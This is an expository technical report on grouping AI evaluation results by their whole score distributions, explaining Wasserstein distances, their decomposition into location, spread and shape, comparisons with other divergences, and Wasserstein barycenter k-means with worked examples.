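# Clustering AI Evaluation Results by Their Whole Score Distributions, Using Wasserstein Barycenters

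## What a mean score leaves out

An AI evaluation is a test in which an AI system attempts a set of tasks and each attempt earns a score. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same system can earn different scores on two attempts at the same task. Evaluators usually average these scores, which hides the differences. Clustering by score distribution instead groups systems, or the tasks they attempt, according to how often each score occurs. One version of the method compares distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far probability must move, at minimum, to turn one distribution into the other. It represents the centre of each group with a Wasserstein barycenter, a kind of average of the group's distributions.

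Statisticians already have several methods for clustering whole distributions, and *Wasserstein k-Centers Clustering for Distributional Data* (2024) compares four of them on synthetic data. But no published study appears to have run the full procedure on AI evaluation scores, so the evidence for using it there is indirect.

### Runs, distributions and quantiles

A run is one scored attempt by a system at one task. A configuration is a model together with its prompt, tools, sampling settings and budget, all of which affect the score. If an evaluator runs a configuration a hundred times, the hundred scores form a score distribution, a record of how often each score occurs. It is usually drawn as a histogram. A peak is a local maximum in the histogram, and a bimodal distribution has two peaks. The tail consists of the rare, extreme scores.

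The quantile function carries the same information in another form. Put the runs in order from the lowest score to the highest. For each fraction $u$ between 0 and 1, the quantile function $Q(u)$ gives the score below which that fraction of runs falls. $Q(0.5)$ is the median, and $Q(0.05)$ marks off the worst 5% of runs. The mean is the area under the curve:

$$\text{mean} = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,du$$

Infinitely many score distributions can have the same mean. For example, the four invented configurations below all have a mean of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation in the table is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

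| Profile | Scores | Quantile function | Standard deviation | Runs scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | always 0.5 | 0.5 throughout | 0 | none |
| Uniform | every score from 0 to 1 equally often | $Q(u) = u$ | 0.289 | 10% |
| Split | 0 in half the runs, 1 in the other half | 0 up to $u = 0.5$, then 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Rare failure | 0 in 5% of runs, about 0.526 otherwise | 0 up to $u = 0.05$, then 0.526 | 0.115 | 5% |

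Which of the four is best depends on the use. If a person can check each result and try again, Split is the best, since five runs include at least one perfect score 97% of the time, while Steady never produces one. Split is probably the worst if nobody checks. Rare failure scores slightly above its mean in 19 runs out of 20, so a brief trial would usually overestimate its mean.

The standard deviation is enough to distinguish these four, and it takes far less computation than clustering distributions. But different distributions can have the same mean and standard deviation. A configuration that scores 0.385 in half its runs and 0.615 in the rest matches Rare failure on both measures but never fails outright.

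The mean leaves out nothing when a task allows only a pass or a fail, because the pass rate then determines the entire distribution. Every configuration with a pass rate of 0.5 on such a task is Split, and clustering the distributions amounts to clustering pass rates. Shape adds information only when scoring uses partial credit or a graded scale, or when the distribution covers many tasks with different pass rates.

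Common evaluation software reduces repeated runs to one number early on. *Scoring and metrics*, a documentation page for the widely used toolkit lm-evaluation-harness, lists three ways to do this. The default keeps only the first repeat's score, and the alternatives are the mean and an estimate of the chance of passing at least once in k attempts. For Split, the default reports 0 or 1 with equal probability. Inspect, the toolkit of the UK's AI Security Institute, offers similar reductions, and UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* gives an example that reduces five repeats to a mean and a chance of passing at least once in five.

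Real score distributions can have nearly equal means but different shapes. In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, Jukiewicz (2025) had 18 language models grade the same 6,081 student answers to programming exercises with 0, 0.5 or 1. The average grade was 0.511 from gpt-4o and 0.515 from gpt-4o-mini. But gpt-4o gave 0.5 to 17% of the answers and gpt-4o-mini gave it to 51%, so the choice of model could change a student's grade for a partly correct program.

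### Ordinary k-means

K-means is a standard way to sort points into groups. The user picks the number of groups, k, and the algorithm starts from k provisional centres. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until no point changes group. The total squared distance from points to their centres never rises from one round to the next, so the procedure always stops. The final grouping may not be the best one, so people commonly run the algorithm from several starting positions and keep the best result. A point can be any list of numbers, and the groups can reflect only differences in those numbers. The four profiles have the same mean, so k-means can't separate them if it is given only their means.

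Jukiewicz clustered models with ordinary k-means, using the number of 0s, 0.5s and 1s that each model awarded. Six groups gave the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer items lie to their own group than to the nearest other group. Clustering on grade counts is already a simple form of distribution clustering, because the counts contain the distribution's shape. But k-means treats the three counts as unrelated. Moving a hundred answers from 0 to 0.5 changes the counts as much as moving them from 0 to 1, although the second change in grade is twice as large. The Wasserstein distance also depends on how far the scores move.

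The study also shows that labels given to groups after clustering can be wrong. Jukiewicz describes the gpt-5 models as giving mostly 1s and very few 0s, but the counts show that gpt-5 gave 2,893 0s, more than either of the other two grades.

### Where the variation comes from

Jukiewicz's distributions run over thousands of different answers, with one grade for each. A hundred runs at a single task would give a distribution of another sort, even if the two histograms looked alike. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the distinction for language model evaluations by writing the score on question $i$ as

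$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

where $x_i$ is the average score the model would earn on that question over endless repeats, and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of the particular run. The law of total variance then splits the variance of the scores in two:

$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \operatorname{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$$

The first term is the variation between questions, and the second is the average variation between runs on the same question. For pass/fail questions whose pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Miller calculates these terms as 1/12 and 1/6, so two thirds of the variance comes from randomness between runs.

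On a hundred pass/fail tasks, one system might always pass the same fifty and always fail the rest, while another passes each task half the time. If an evaluator pools all the runs, both systems have the Split profile, with the same mean and a variance of 1/4. The variance is entirely between tasks for the first system and entirely within tasks for the second. Clustering the pooled distributions would therefore group the two systems together, while clustering task by task would separate them.

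*HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well language models operate particle physics software, reports how much both average scores and individual task results vary between repeated runs. Ten model deployments each ran the suite five times, and the average score hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 0.0126 between repeats. Most of the variation in task results was between tasks, but 49 of the 280 pairs of deployment and task (about one in six) did not give the same pass or fail result all five times.

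Repeated sampling on one prompt gives a configuration's score distribution on one task. This distribution is the object to cluster, and it shows how far a user can rely on a single attempt. The amount of variation depends on what the score measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 samples of each. Repeated sampling accounted for 11% of the variance in the originality of the ideas and 34% of the variance in their number. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), drawing another response to the same prompt accounted for 25% of the variance in how useful the responses were, while the choice of model alone accounted for 7.4%.

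Sampling settings change the shape too. Evaluators sometimes set temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, to zero to get rid of noise. Miller advises against this and gives an example in which a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, every question becomes a certain pass or a certain fail. The distribution of expected scores across questions changes from the Uniform profile above to the Split profile, so the variance between questions triples while the mean stays at 0.5. The same model run at two temperatures therefore counts as two configurations.

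Scores can vary across **different prompts**, which may be different tasks or different wordings of the same task. A distribution over tasks shows where a system is strong and weak. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, give the example of a biology benchmark on which a model gets 90% in microbiology and 50% in plant biology, so the average describes neither. According to Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, if only the exact questions in an evaluation matter, as in a driving test with published questions, an evaluator needs to measure only the variation between repeated answers. In most evaluations, the questions matter as a sample of similar ones, so the choice of questions adds uncertainty too.

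A distribution over prompt wordings shows how robust a model's score is to rephrasing. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates this from sampling noise by computing one standard deviation over ten random seeds with fixed wording and another over 30 wordings at temperature zero. If refusals leave fewer than two valid answers, the standard deviation over seeds is treated as undefined, not zero, because a zero would make a model that always refused look perfectly steady. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats a change in an agent's harness, the software that supplies its system prompt, tools and loop, as another prompt variant.

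Developers can train the same design several times with different random seeds. Evaluating the resulting models shows what the training recipe tends to produce, which matters more to a developer than to someone using one finished model. Scores across seeds can be bimodal. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found this in models learning addition, where the most common score jumped as model size increased, while the mean rose more smoothly.

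**Different judges.** A judge, which is a language model that scores another system's outputs, can add variation to the scores even when the outputs do not change. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models judged one another on a conversation benchmark. Three different models came first depending on the judge, and the model that ranked last by consensus tied for first when it was the judge. Scores also vary when the same judge is called repeatedly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 44.7% of the variance in scores was noise within a question. Changing judges can add more variation than repeating calls to one judge. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the standard deviation between judges was two to four times that between repeated calls to one judge.

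So two peaks in a score distribution may come from pooling the scores of a strict judge and a lenient one. To learn about the system, an evaluator has to use the same judge throughout or cluster each judge's scores separately. An evaluator who wants to learn about the judges can cluster the judges, as Jukiewicz in effect did.

Studies that break down the error in an average can make repeated runs seem unimportant. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the choice of judge contributed 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and repeated runs contributed less than 0.5%. Scores varied widely between runs on individual items, but averaging over many items removed most of that variation. Someone estimating a mean therefore has reason to do few repeated runs, but someone who wants the shape of the distribution on each item needs the data those runs provide.

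### Grouping answers and grouping distributions

Clustering can also group individual answers by how much they resemble each other. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, built a tool that draws many answers to one prompt as overlapping paths through a graph. When they asked a model for a short biography of an invented historical figure, most of the characters were called Elara, a pattern that a score would not show.

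Each distribution contains the scores from all the runs of one task, configuration or model, so clustering distributions shows which of them vary in the same way. Forty configurations with fifty runs each can be clustered as 2,000 separate answers or as forty distributions. Clustering the distributions could show that six configurations share the Split profile while the rest are close to Steady, but not what those six do when they score 0.

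Different behaviours can produce equal scores. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) examined 2,550 outputs and separated wrong answers from answers that hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion. Both count as zero. One peak in the score distribution may therefore contain several behavioural modes, meaning distinct ways in which a system acts.

To judge the method, we need to know when grouping distributions reveals a difference that doesn't show up in the mean or in another simple summary, such as the standard deviation. That requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

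## How the Wasserstein distance compares two distributions

In 1781 the French mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of earth into a new shape with the least work. The Wasserstein distance applies the same idea to probability distributions. Here, one configuration's score distribution is the pile, and another's is the new shape. Each run is a lump of earth positioned at its score. The work of moving a lump is its weight times the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance is the least total work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Computer scientists often call it the earth mover's distance.

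A transport plan describes one complete rearrangement. For every pair of scores $x$ and $y$, it gives the amount of probability $\pi(x,y)$ that moves from $x$ to $y$. The amounts leaving each $x$ must add up to the probability that the first distribution has there, and the amounts arriving at each $y$ must add up to the probability that the second distribution has there. Many plans meet these conditions, and the distance depends on the cheapest:

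$$W_p(P,Q) = \left(\min_{\pi}\sum_{x,y}|x-y|^p\,\pi(x,y)\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$ this is W1, the average distance moved. With $p=2$ it is W2, the square root of the average squared distance moved. Squaring gives long moves more weight. Moving one run by 0.4 adds as much to W1 as moving two runs by 0.2, but as much to squared W2 as moving four runs by 0.2.

The term $|x-y|$ is the ground distance, which is the distance between two individual scores. Using it assumes that a step from 0.1 to 0.2 matters as much as a step from 0.8 to 0.9, which is not true of every grading scale.

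### Sorting and pairing

Finding the optimal transport plan is usually slow. For two sets of $n$ points, the known exact algorithms take time that grows at least as fast as $n^3$, according to Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*. But when each run's score is a single number, sorting the scores is enough to find the plan.

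In their proof, Ramdas and colleagues consider plans whose moves cross. Suppose a plan moves one run from 0.2 to 0.7 and another from 0.6 to 0.5. The total distance is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. If the two runs swap destinations, the total is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Swapping the destinations of crossing moves never raises the total distance, and it always lowers the total squared distance. So at least one plan with the smallest total has no crossings, and that plan matches the scores in order, from lowest to highest.

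For example, suppose configuration A scores 0.8, 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2 in five runs, and configuration B scores 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. Sorting both lists gives these pairs:

| Rank | A | B | Difference | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.038 |

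W1 is the average difference, 0.14, and W2 is the square root of 0.038, or 0.195. Pairing the runs in the order they happened would have given an average difference of 0.30.

If the two configurations have different numbers of runs, their quantile functions take the place of the sorted lists. The textbook *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) gives the general formula for single numbers:

$$W_p(P,Q)^p = \int_0^1 |Q_1(u)-Q_2(u)|^p\,du$$

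Here $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the quantile functions of the two distributions. Chen, King and Yu (2026), in *Taylor Diagram and Wasserstein Distance for Model Evaluation*, used this formula to compare a reference sample of 10,000 draws with seven other samples of 15,000 to 40,000 draws. They evaluated all the quantile functions at the same fractions. The nearest sample was 20,000 draws from the same distribution as the reference. After they removed the difference in means, its W2 distance was 0.173. The distance was not zero because two finite samples from the same distribution are never exactly alike.

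If one configuration scores at least as high as the other at every fraction $u$, the gaps between their quantile functions all have the same sign. By the quantile formula, W1 then equals the difference between the two means and adds no information beyond it. W1 is larger than that difference only when the quantile functions cross. They cross in the five-run example, where A is behind at the two lowest ranks and ahead at the fourth, so W1 is 0.14 although the means differ by only 0.1.

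### Location, spread and shape

Two distributions can be far apart because their means differ, because one is more spread out, or because their shapes differ. Squared W2 can be divided into these three parts. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the means and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the standard deviations, and let $r$ be the correlation between the two quantile functions. Taking the means out of the quantile functions leaves $(m_1-m_2)^2$ plus the average squared gap between the centred functions. That gap is $s_1^2+s_2^2-2rs_1s_2$, and rearranging it gives

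$$W_2^2 = (m_1-m_2)^2 + (s_1-s_2)^2 + 2s_1s_2(1-r)$$

Chen and colleagues credit this formula to Irpino and Romano, who called the three terms location, size and shape. This report calls the second term "spread" because that word is clearer here. In the five-run example, the location term is 0.010, the spread term 0.024 and the shape term 0.004, for a total of 0.038. So most of the distance between A and B comes from A's scores being less consistent than B's.

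*Basic statistics for distributional symbolic variables* (2011) explains $r$ with a quantile–quantile plot, which plots each quantile of one distribution against the same quantile of the other. $r$ is the correlation of the plotted points. It is never negative, because quantile functions never decrease, and it equals 1 only when one distribution is a shifted and stretched copy of the other. If one distribution has a single score, its standard deviation is zero and $r$ is undefined, but the shape term is zero whatever value $r$ is assigned.

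The four profiles from the previous section all have a mean of 0.5, so the location term is zero for every pair:

| Pair | $r$ | Spread term | Shape term | W2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady and Split | – | 0.250 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Steady and Uniform | – | 0.083 | 0 | 0.289 |
| Steady and Rare failure | – | 0.013 | 0 | 0.115 |
| Split and Uniform | 0.87 | 0.045 | 0.039 | 0.289 |
| Uniform and Rare failure | 0.38 | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.267 |
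| Split and Rare failure | 0.23 | 0.148 | 0.088 | 0.487 |

The distance from Steady to any other profile equals that profile's standard deviation, so for these three pairs W2 adds no information beyond it. The shape term affects W2 only when both configurations' scores vary from run to run.

The shape term can be small even when the histograms look very different. Split has two peaks and Uniform has none, but $r$ is 0.87 because both quantile functions rise from 0 to 1. More than half of the squared distance between them comes from spread. A large W2 therefore does not indicate that one of the distributions is bimodal. To find out why two configurations are far apart, an evaluator has to look at the three terms separately.

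Rare failure is closer to Steady than to either of the others, so a clustering based on W2 would tend to group a configuration that fails outright in 5% of runs with one that never fails. W1 would make this worse, because it puts Rare failure 0.05 from Steady and Split 0.5 from Steady, a ratio of one to ten. By W2, the ratio is a little less than one to four. W2 is better for finding rare failures because squaring the distances gives more weight to the few runs that must move far.

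W2 can distinguish two configurations that have the same mean and standard deviation but different shapes. For example, the configuration from the previous section that scores 0.385 in half its runs and 0.615 in the rest matches Rare failure on both measures. The W2 distance between the two is 0.142, and all of it comes from the shape term. Either one is closer to Steady, at a distance of 0.115, than to the other.

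Evaluators can also use the three terms to guide the clustering. Those who already have a ranking by mean score can subtract each configuration's mean before computing distances, so that the groups reflect only spread and shape. *Dynamic Clustering of Histogram Data Based on Adaptive Squared Wasserstein Distances* (2011) uses the same decomposition to cluster histograms.

### Pass/fail scores

On a single pass/fail task, every run scores 0 or 1. The quantile function of a configuration with pass rate $p$ stays at 0 until $u = 1-p$ and then jumps to 1. For a configuration with pass rate $q$, the jump comes at $u = 1-q$. The two functions differ only between the jumps. That stretch has length $|p-q|$, and the gap along it is exactly 1. Since 1 squared is still 1,

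$$W_1 = W_2^2 = |p-q|$$

The distance therefore depends only on the two pass rates, which are also the means.

W2 can even mislead on pass/fail data, because it is the square root of $|p-q|$ and so exaggerates small differences. Pass rates of 0.50 and 0.51 are 0.1 apart, while 0.50 and 0.60 are only 0.32 apart. The decomposition can mislead too. For pass rates of 0.5 and 0.9, squared W2 is 0.4, which consists of 0.16 for location, 0.04 for spread and 0.20 for shape. Shape makes up half of the total even though the pass rates alone determine both distributions, so a large shape term on pass/fail data is not evidence of a difference beyond the mean.

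For a set of pass/fail tasks, an evaluator can compare the distributions of task pass rates rather than pool the runs. In the previous section's example, one system always passes the same fifty tasks out of a hundred, and the other passes every task half the time. The distance between their pooled runs is zero. But the first system's task pass rates have the Split profile and the second's have the Steady profile, so the W2 distance between those distributions is 0.5.

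This works only with enough runs per task. With one run per task, every observed pass rate is 0 or 1, and both systems look like Split. With five, the observed rates of the system that passes half the time would still vary by chance around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.22.

Sorting also discards which task had which pass rate. Two systems that pass opposite halves of a benchmark have a Wasserstein distance of zero, although they never succeed on the same task. Chen and colleagues show how large this effect can be by comparing a neural network's hourly predictions of cloud cover at one site with a detailed climate simulation over nine months. With the means removed, the typical error was 5.09 when they matched the values hour by hour, but the W2 distance was 2.79 because it doesn't penalize a correct value predicted for the wrong hour. An evaluator who cares which tasks a system fails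 should compare systems task by task.

### Other ways to compare distributions

Most other measures of the difference between two distributions do not depend on how far apart the scores are. For example, one configuration (the close pair) scores 0.45 or 0.55 equally often, and another (the wide pair) scores 0.05 or 0.95 equally often. The table gives the distance of each from Steady, which always scores 0.5.

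| Measure | Close pair | Wide pair |
|---|---|---|
| W1 and W2 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, kernel width 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.794 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, kernel width 0.02 | 1.223 | 1.225 |
| Energy distance | 0.05 | 0.45 |

**Kullback–Leibler divergence.** This measure compares the probabilities that two distributions give to each score:

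$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \| Q)$ is infinite whenever $P$ includes a score that never occurs in $Q$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinities by comparing each distribution with the mixture of the two, but it reaches its maximum of log 2 (about 0.693) whenever the distributions have no scores in common. *Unbalanced Optimal Transport, from Theory to Numerics* (2022) explains that divergences of this kind compare distributions point by point and ignore how close the points are. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), a paper on training image generators, gives an example with two parallel lines. As the lines move apart, the Wasserstein distance grows in proportion to the gap, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at log 2 whenever the gap is nonzero.

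As two narrow peaks move apart, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them grows until they no longer overlap, then stays constant however far apart they are. Fleuret demonstrates this in the lecture handout *Wasserstein GAN* by sliding one peak away from the other.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence has an advantage over W1 when it matters whether something ever happens. Suppose one agent deletes a user's files in one run out of a thousand, scoring 0 on that run and 1 on the rest, while another agent always scores 1. W1 between them is 0.001, which would hardly affect a clustering. The divergence of the first agent from the second is infinite, and a safety evaluator may well prefer that result. But in a test with few runs, one unlucky result is enough to make the divergence infinite. It is also asymmetric, since the divergence of the second agent from the first is only 0.001.

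**Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.** A cumulative curve gives, for each score, the fraction of runs at or below it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between two such curves, while W1 is the area between them. The largest gap can be a poor guide to how much two configurations differ, because a tiny improvement in most runs can produce a larger gap than failure in half of them. Steady always scores 0.5 and 95% of Rare failure's runs score 0.526, so the statistic for this pair is 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. Half of Split's runs fail, but the statistic for Steady and Split is only 0.5.

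The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is a good tool for testing whether two samples come from the same distribution. Ramdas and colleagues show that, for continuous scores, its threshold for a significant result is the same whatever the underlying distribution. The threshold for the ordinary Wasserstein distance depends on the distribution, so an evaluator has to estimate it by resampling or shuffling the runs. Stretching part of the score scale without reordering the scores also leaves the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic unchanged, so it is safer when an evaluator trusts the order of the grades but not the gaps between them.

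**Maximum mean discrepancy.** This measure starts from a kernel, a function $k$ that says how similar two scores are. A common choice is $k(a,b)=\exp(-(a-b)^2/\gamma^2)$, where $\gamma$ sets the width within which scores count as similar. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity within each distribution minus twice the average similarity between them:

$$D^2 = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

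Here $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average similarity of two independent scores from the first distribution, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ is the same for the second, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ is the average similarity of a score from one and a score from the other. The table shows how strongly the distances depend on the width. At a width of 0.5, the wide pair is much farther from Steady than the close pair is. At 0.02, scores 0.05 apart count as completely dissimilar, and the two distances are almost equal.

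A common rule sets the kernel width to the median distance between points in the pooled data. According to *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016), this often works well but fails when the scale at which two distributions differ is unlike the scale of their overall variation. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (2017) found that the rule can choose too large a width when the distributions differ in variance. This matters for evaluation scores because two configurations with equal means may differ mainly in spread.

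The main advantage of maximum mean discrepancy is in data with many dimensions, such as numerical representations of text. Ramdas and colleagues note that its estimation error does not depend on the number of dimensions, while the error of the Wasserstein distance shrinks more slowly with sample size as the number of dimensions grows. For single scores, which have only one dimension, *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) finds that tests based on either measure improve at the same rate, with the smallest difference they can reliably detect halving when the number of runs quadruples.

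The energy distance is closely related and needs no width. It is twice the average distance between a score from one distribution and a score from the other, minus the average distance between two scores from the first distribution, minus the same average for the second. In the example it gives the same values as W1 and W2. It is a serious alternative to the Wasserstein distance for deciding whether two configurations differ.

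K-means clustering needs both a distance between distributions and a way to average a group of them into a centre. Horvath, Issa and Muguruza (2021), in *Clustering Market Regimes Using the Wasserstein Distance*, grouped periods of financial returns by their distributions. They rejected the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic because it was too insensitive and had no natural way to average a group. They also rejected the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which would have required estimating a smooth density from each sample and whose averages are harder to compute. They chose the Wasserstein distance because, for distributions of single numbers, it requires only sorting the values, and its average is also quick to compute. They judged the finished clusters with maximum mean discrepancy instead, to avoid evaluating them with the same distance that had formed them.

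### Categories without an order

The Wasserstein distance is the wrong choice when outcomes are categories with no natural order, because it depends on how the evaluator numbers them. Suppose each of two agents completes 60 of 100 runs. The first refuses in 30 runs and times out in 10, and the second refuses in 10 and times out in 30. If the evaluator numbers a refusal 0, a timeout 1 and a completed run 2, 20 runs have to move one step, and W1 is 0.2. If the evaluator numbers a refusal 0, a completed run 1 and a timeout 2, the same 20 runs have to move two steps, and W1 doubles to 0.4.

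The evaluator can avoid this by setting the ground distance between any two different categories to 1. *Computational Optimal Transport* shows that W1 then equals the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the category frequencies. For the two agents it is 0.2, however the categories are numbered. But the evaluator can compute total variation directly from the frequencies, so transport plans are unnecessary. The Kullback–Leibler divergence also works on unordered categories.

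The Wasserstein distance makes sense for ordered categories, such as answers on an agreement scale. Moving an answer from "strongly agree" to "agree" adds less to the distance than moving it to "strongly disagree", whereas the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences don't depend on the order of the answers. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) uses the Wasserstein distance to compare the survey answers of language models with those of people. It divides W1 by the number of answer options minus one, so that the largest possible distance is 1 on every question.

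*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar normalised distance to test whether language models know how public opinion has changed in 72 countries. It includes only questions with ordered answers. The paper argues that the most common answer is a bad summary of the distribution. In Bangladesh, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018, but "very bad" was still the most common answer. In the United States, the most common view of conflict between the unemployed and people with jobs changed between 1987 and 1992, although the distribution had hardly moved.

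In both cases, the change in the mean answer would have been enough to measure the shift in opinion. With the options numbered in order and normalised in the same way, the Bangladeshi mean moved by 0.25. W1 is also 0.25, because opinion shifted in the same direction at every quantile. In the United States, the mean moved by 0.021 and W1 is 0.024.

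## Barycenters and the k-means algorithm for distributions

When k-means sorts score distributions, the centre of each group is itself a distribution. Agueh and Carlier (2011), in *Barycenters in the Wasserstein space*, introduced a centre of this kind, the Wasserstein barycenter. For distributions $P_1,\dots,P_N$, it is the distribution $P$ that minimises the average squared distance to all of them:

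$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_2^2(P,P_i)$$

The ordinary mean of a list of numbers has the same property, since no other number has a smaller total squared distance to them. Agueh and Carlier extended an earlier construction by McCann, who described a path between two distributions along which every lump of probability moves in a straight line to its destination. The barycenter of two distributions is the midpoint of that path, where every lump has covered half its distance.

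### Averaging quantile functions

When each score is a single number, the barycenter has a simple formula. Its quantile function is the average of the members' quantile functions:

$$\bar{Q}(u)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Q_i(u)$$

The proof in *Characterization of barycenters in the Wasserstein space by averaging optimal transport maps* (2012) uses two facts. First, squared W2 is the squared gap between two quantile functions, added up over all fractions $u$. The mean of the members' values at each fraction minimises the total squared gap there, so taking the mean at every fraction minimises the whole sum. Second, an average of non-decreasing functions is also non-decreasing, so the result is a valid quantile function.

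Each quantile of the barycenter is therefore the average of the members' quantiles at the same fraction. For example, its median is the average of the members' medians. *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* (2026) uses this property to estimate barycenters one quantile at a time. When all members have the same number of runs, an evaluator can compute the barycenter by sorting each member's scores and averaging the scores at each rank. In the five-run example from the previous section, the sorted scores were 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8 for configuration A and 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for configuration B. Their barycenter has the scores 0.25, 0.35, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.8.

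Every member counts equally here, however many runs it has. Cuturi and Doucet (2014) point out in *Fast Computation of Wasserstein Barycenters* that the definition also allows unequal weights. An evaluator could therefore give more weight to configurations with more runs.

### Barycenter and mixture

A mixture also combines several distributions, but it does so by pooling their runs, so it contains only scores that some run received. A barycenter averages the scores at each quantile, which can produce new scores. For example, if two configurations have pass rates of 0.2 and 0.8 on a pass/fail task, their quantile functions differ only between $u=0.2$ and $u=0.8$, where one is 0 and the other is 1. The barycenter's score there is the average, 0.5, which no run received.

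| Distribution | Runs scoring 0 | Runs scoring 0.5 | Runs scoring 1 | Standard deviation | Total squared W2 distance to the two members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate 0.2 | 80% | none | 20% | 0.40 | – |
| Pass rate 0.8 | 20% | none | 80% | 0.40 | – |
| Barycenter | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Mixture | 50% | none | 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The barycenter puts 60% of its probability on a score that the task does not allow. It is still a better centre than the mixture by the method's criterion, because its total squared distance to the members is half as large. If the centre had to be a pass/fail distribution, every pass rate from 0.2 to 0.8 would give the same, higher total of 0.60.

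The barycenter and the mixture have the same mean if all members have the same number of runs, but they differ in spread. The mixture's variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means, so differences between those means widen the mixture. The barycenter's standard deviation is at most the average of the members' standard deviations, and it is often smaller, as in the table, because high and low scores partly cancel when the quantile functions have different shapes.

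For some groups, the barycenter is a more sensible summary than the mixture. Suppose one configuration has a narrow peak at 0.3 and another has the same narrow peak at 0.7. The mixture has two peaks, although neither configuration is bimodal. The barycenter has one narrow peak at 0.5, preserving the shape they share. Cuturi and Doucet illustrate this with 30 images of two nested ellipses, treating each image's brightness as a distribution over its pixels. Averaging the images pixel by pixel, which amounts to taking the mixture, gives a smear, while the barycenter is a clear picture of two nested ellipses.

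A barycenter therefore describes the typical shape of a group's distributions, not the scores its members produce. To find out how often a group's members score 0, or whether any ever scores 0.5, an evaluator has to look at the mixture or the members themselves.

### The algorithm

Wasserstein k-means follows the steps of ordinary k-means. Domazakis, Drivaliaris and colleagues (2019), in *Clustering measure-valued data with Wasserstein barycenters*, who used it to group eurozone countries by their government bond yields, set it out as follows:

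1. Choose k of the distributions as starting centres, either at random or by a rule such as taking the ones farthest apart.
2. Assign each distribution to the centre nearest to it by W2.
3. Replace each centre with the barycenter of the distributions in its group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centres no longer move appreciably.

As Domazakis and colleagues point out, a distribution in step 2 can join a group whose mean is not the nearest, because W2 also depends on spread. Suppose a configuration has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.30. One centre has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If all three have the same shape, the squared distance is 0.065 to the first centre and 0.010 to the second, so the configuration joins the second group even though its mean is closer to the first.

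Horvath and colleagues stop the algorithm when the distances the centres moved in the last round sum to less than a chosen tolerance. As in ordinary k-means, the total squared distance between distributions and their centres never rises, because step 2 assigns each distribution to its nearest centre and step 3 gives each group the centre with the smallest total squared distance to its members.

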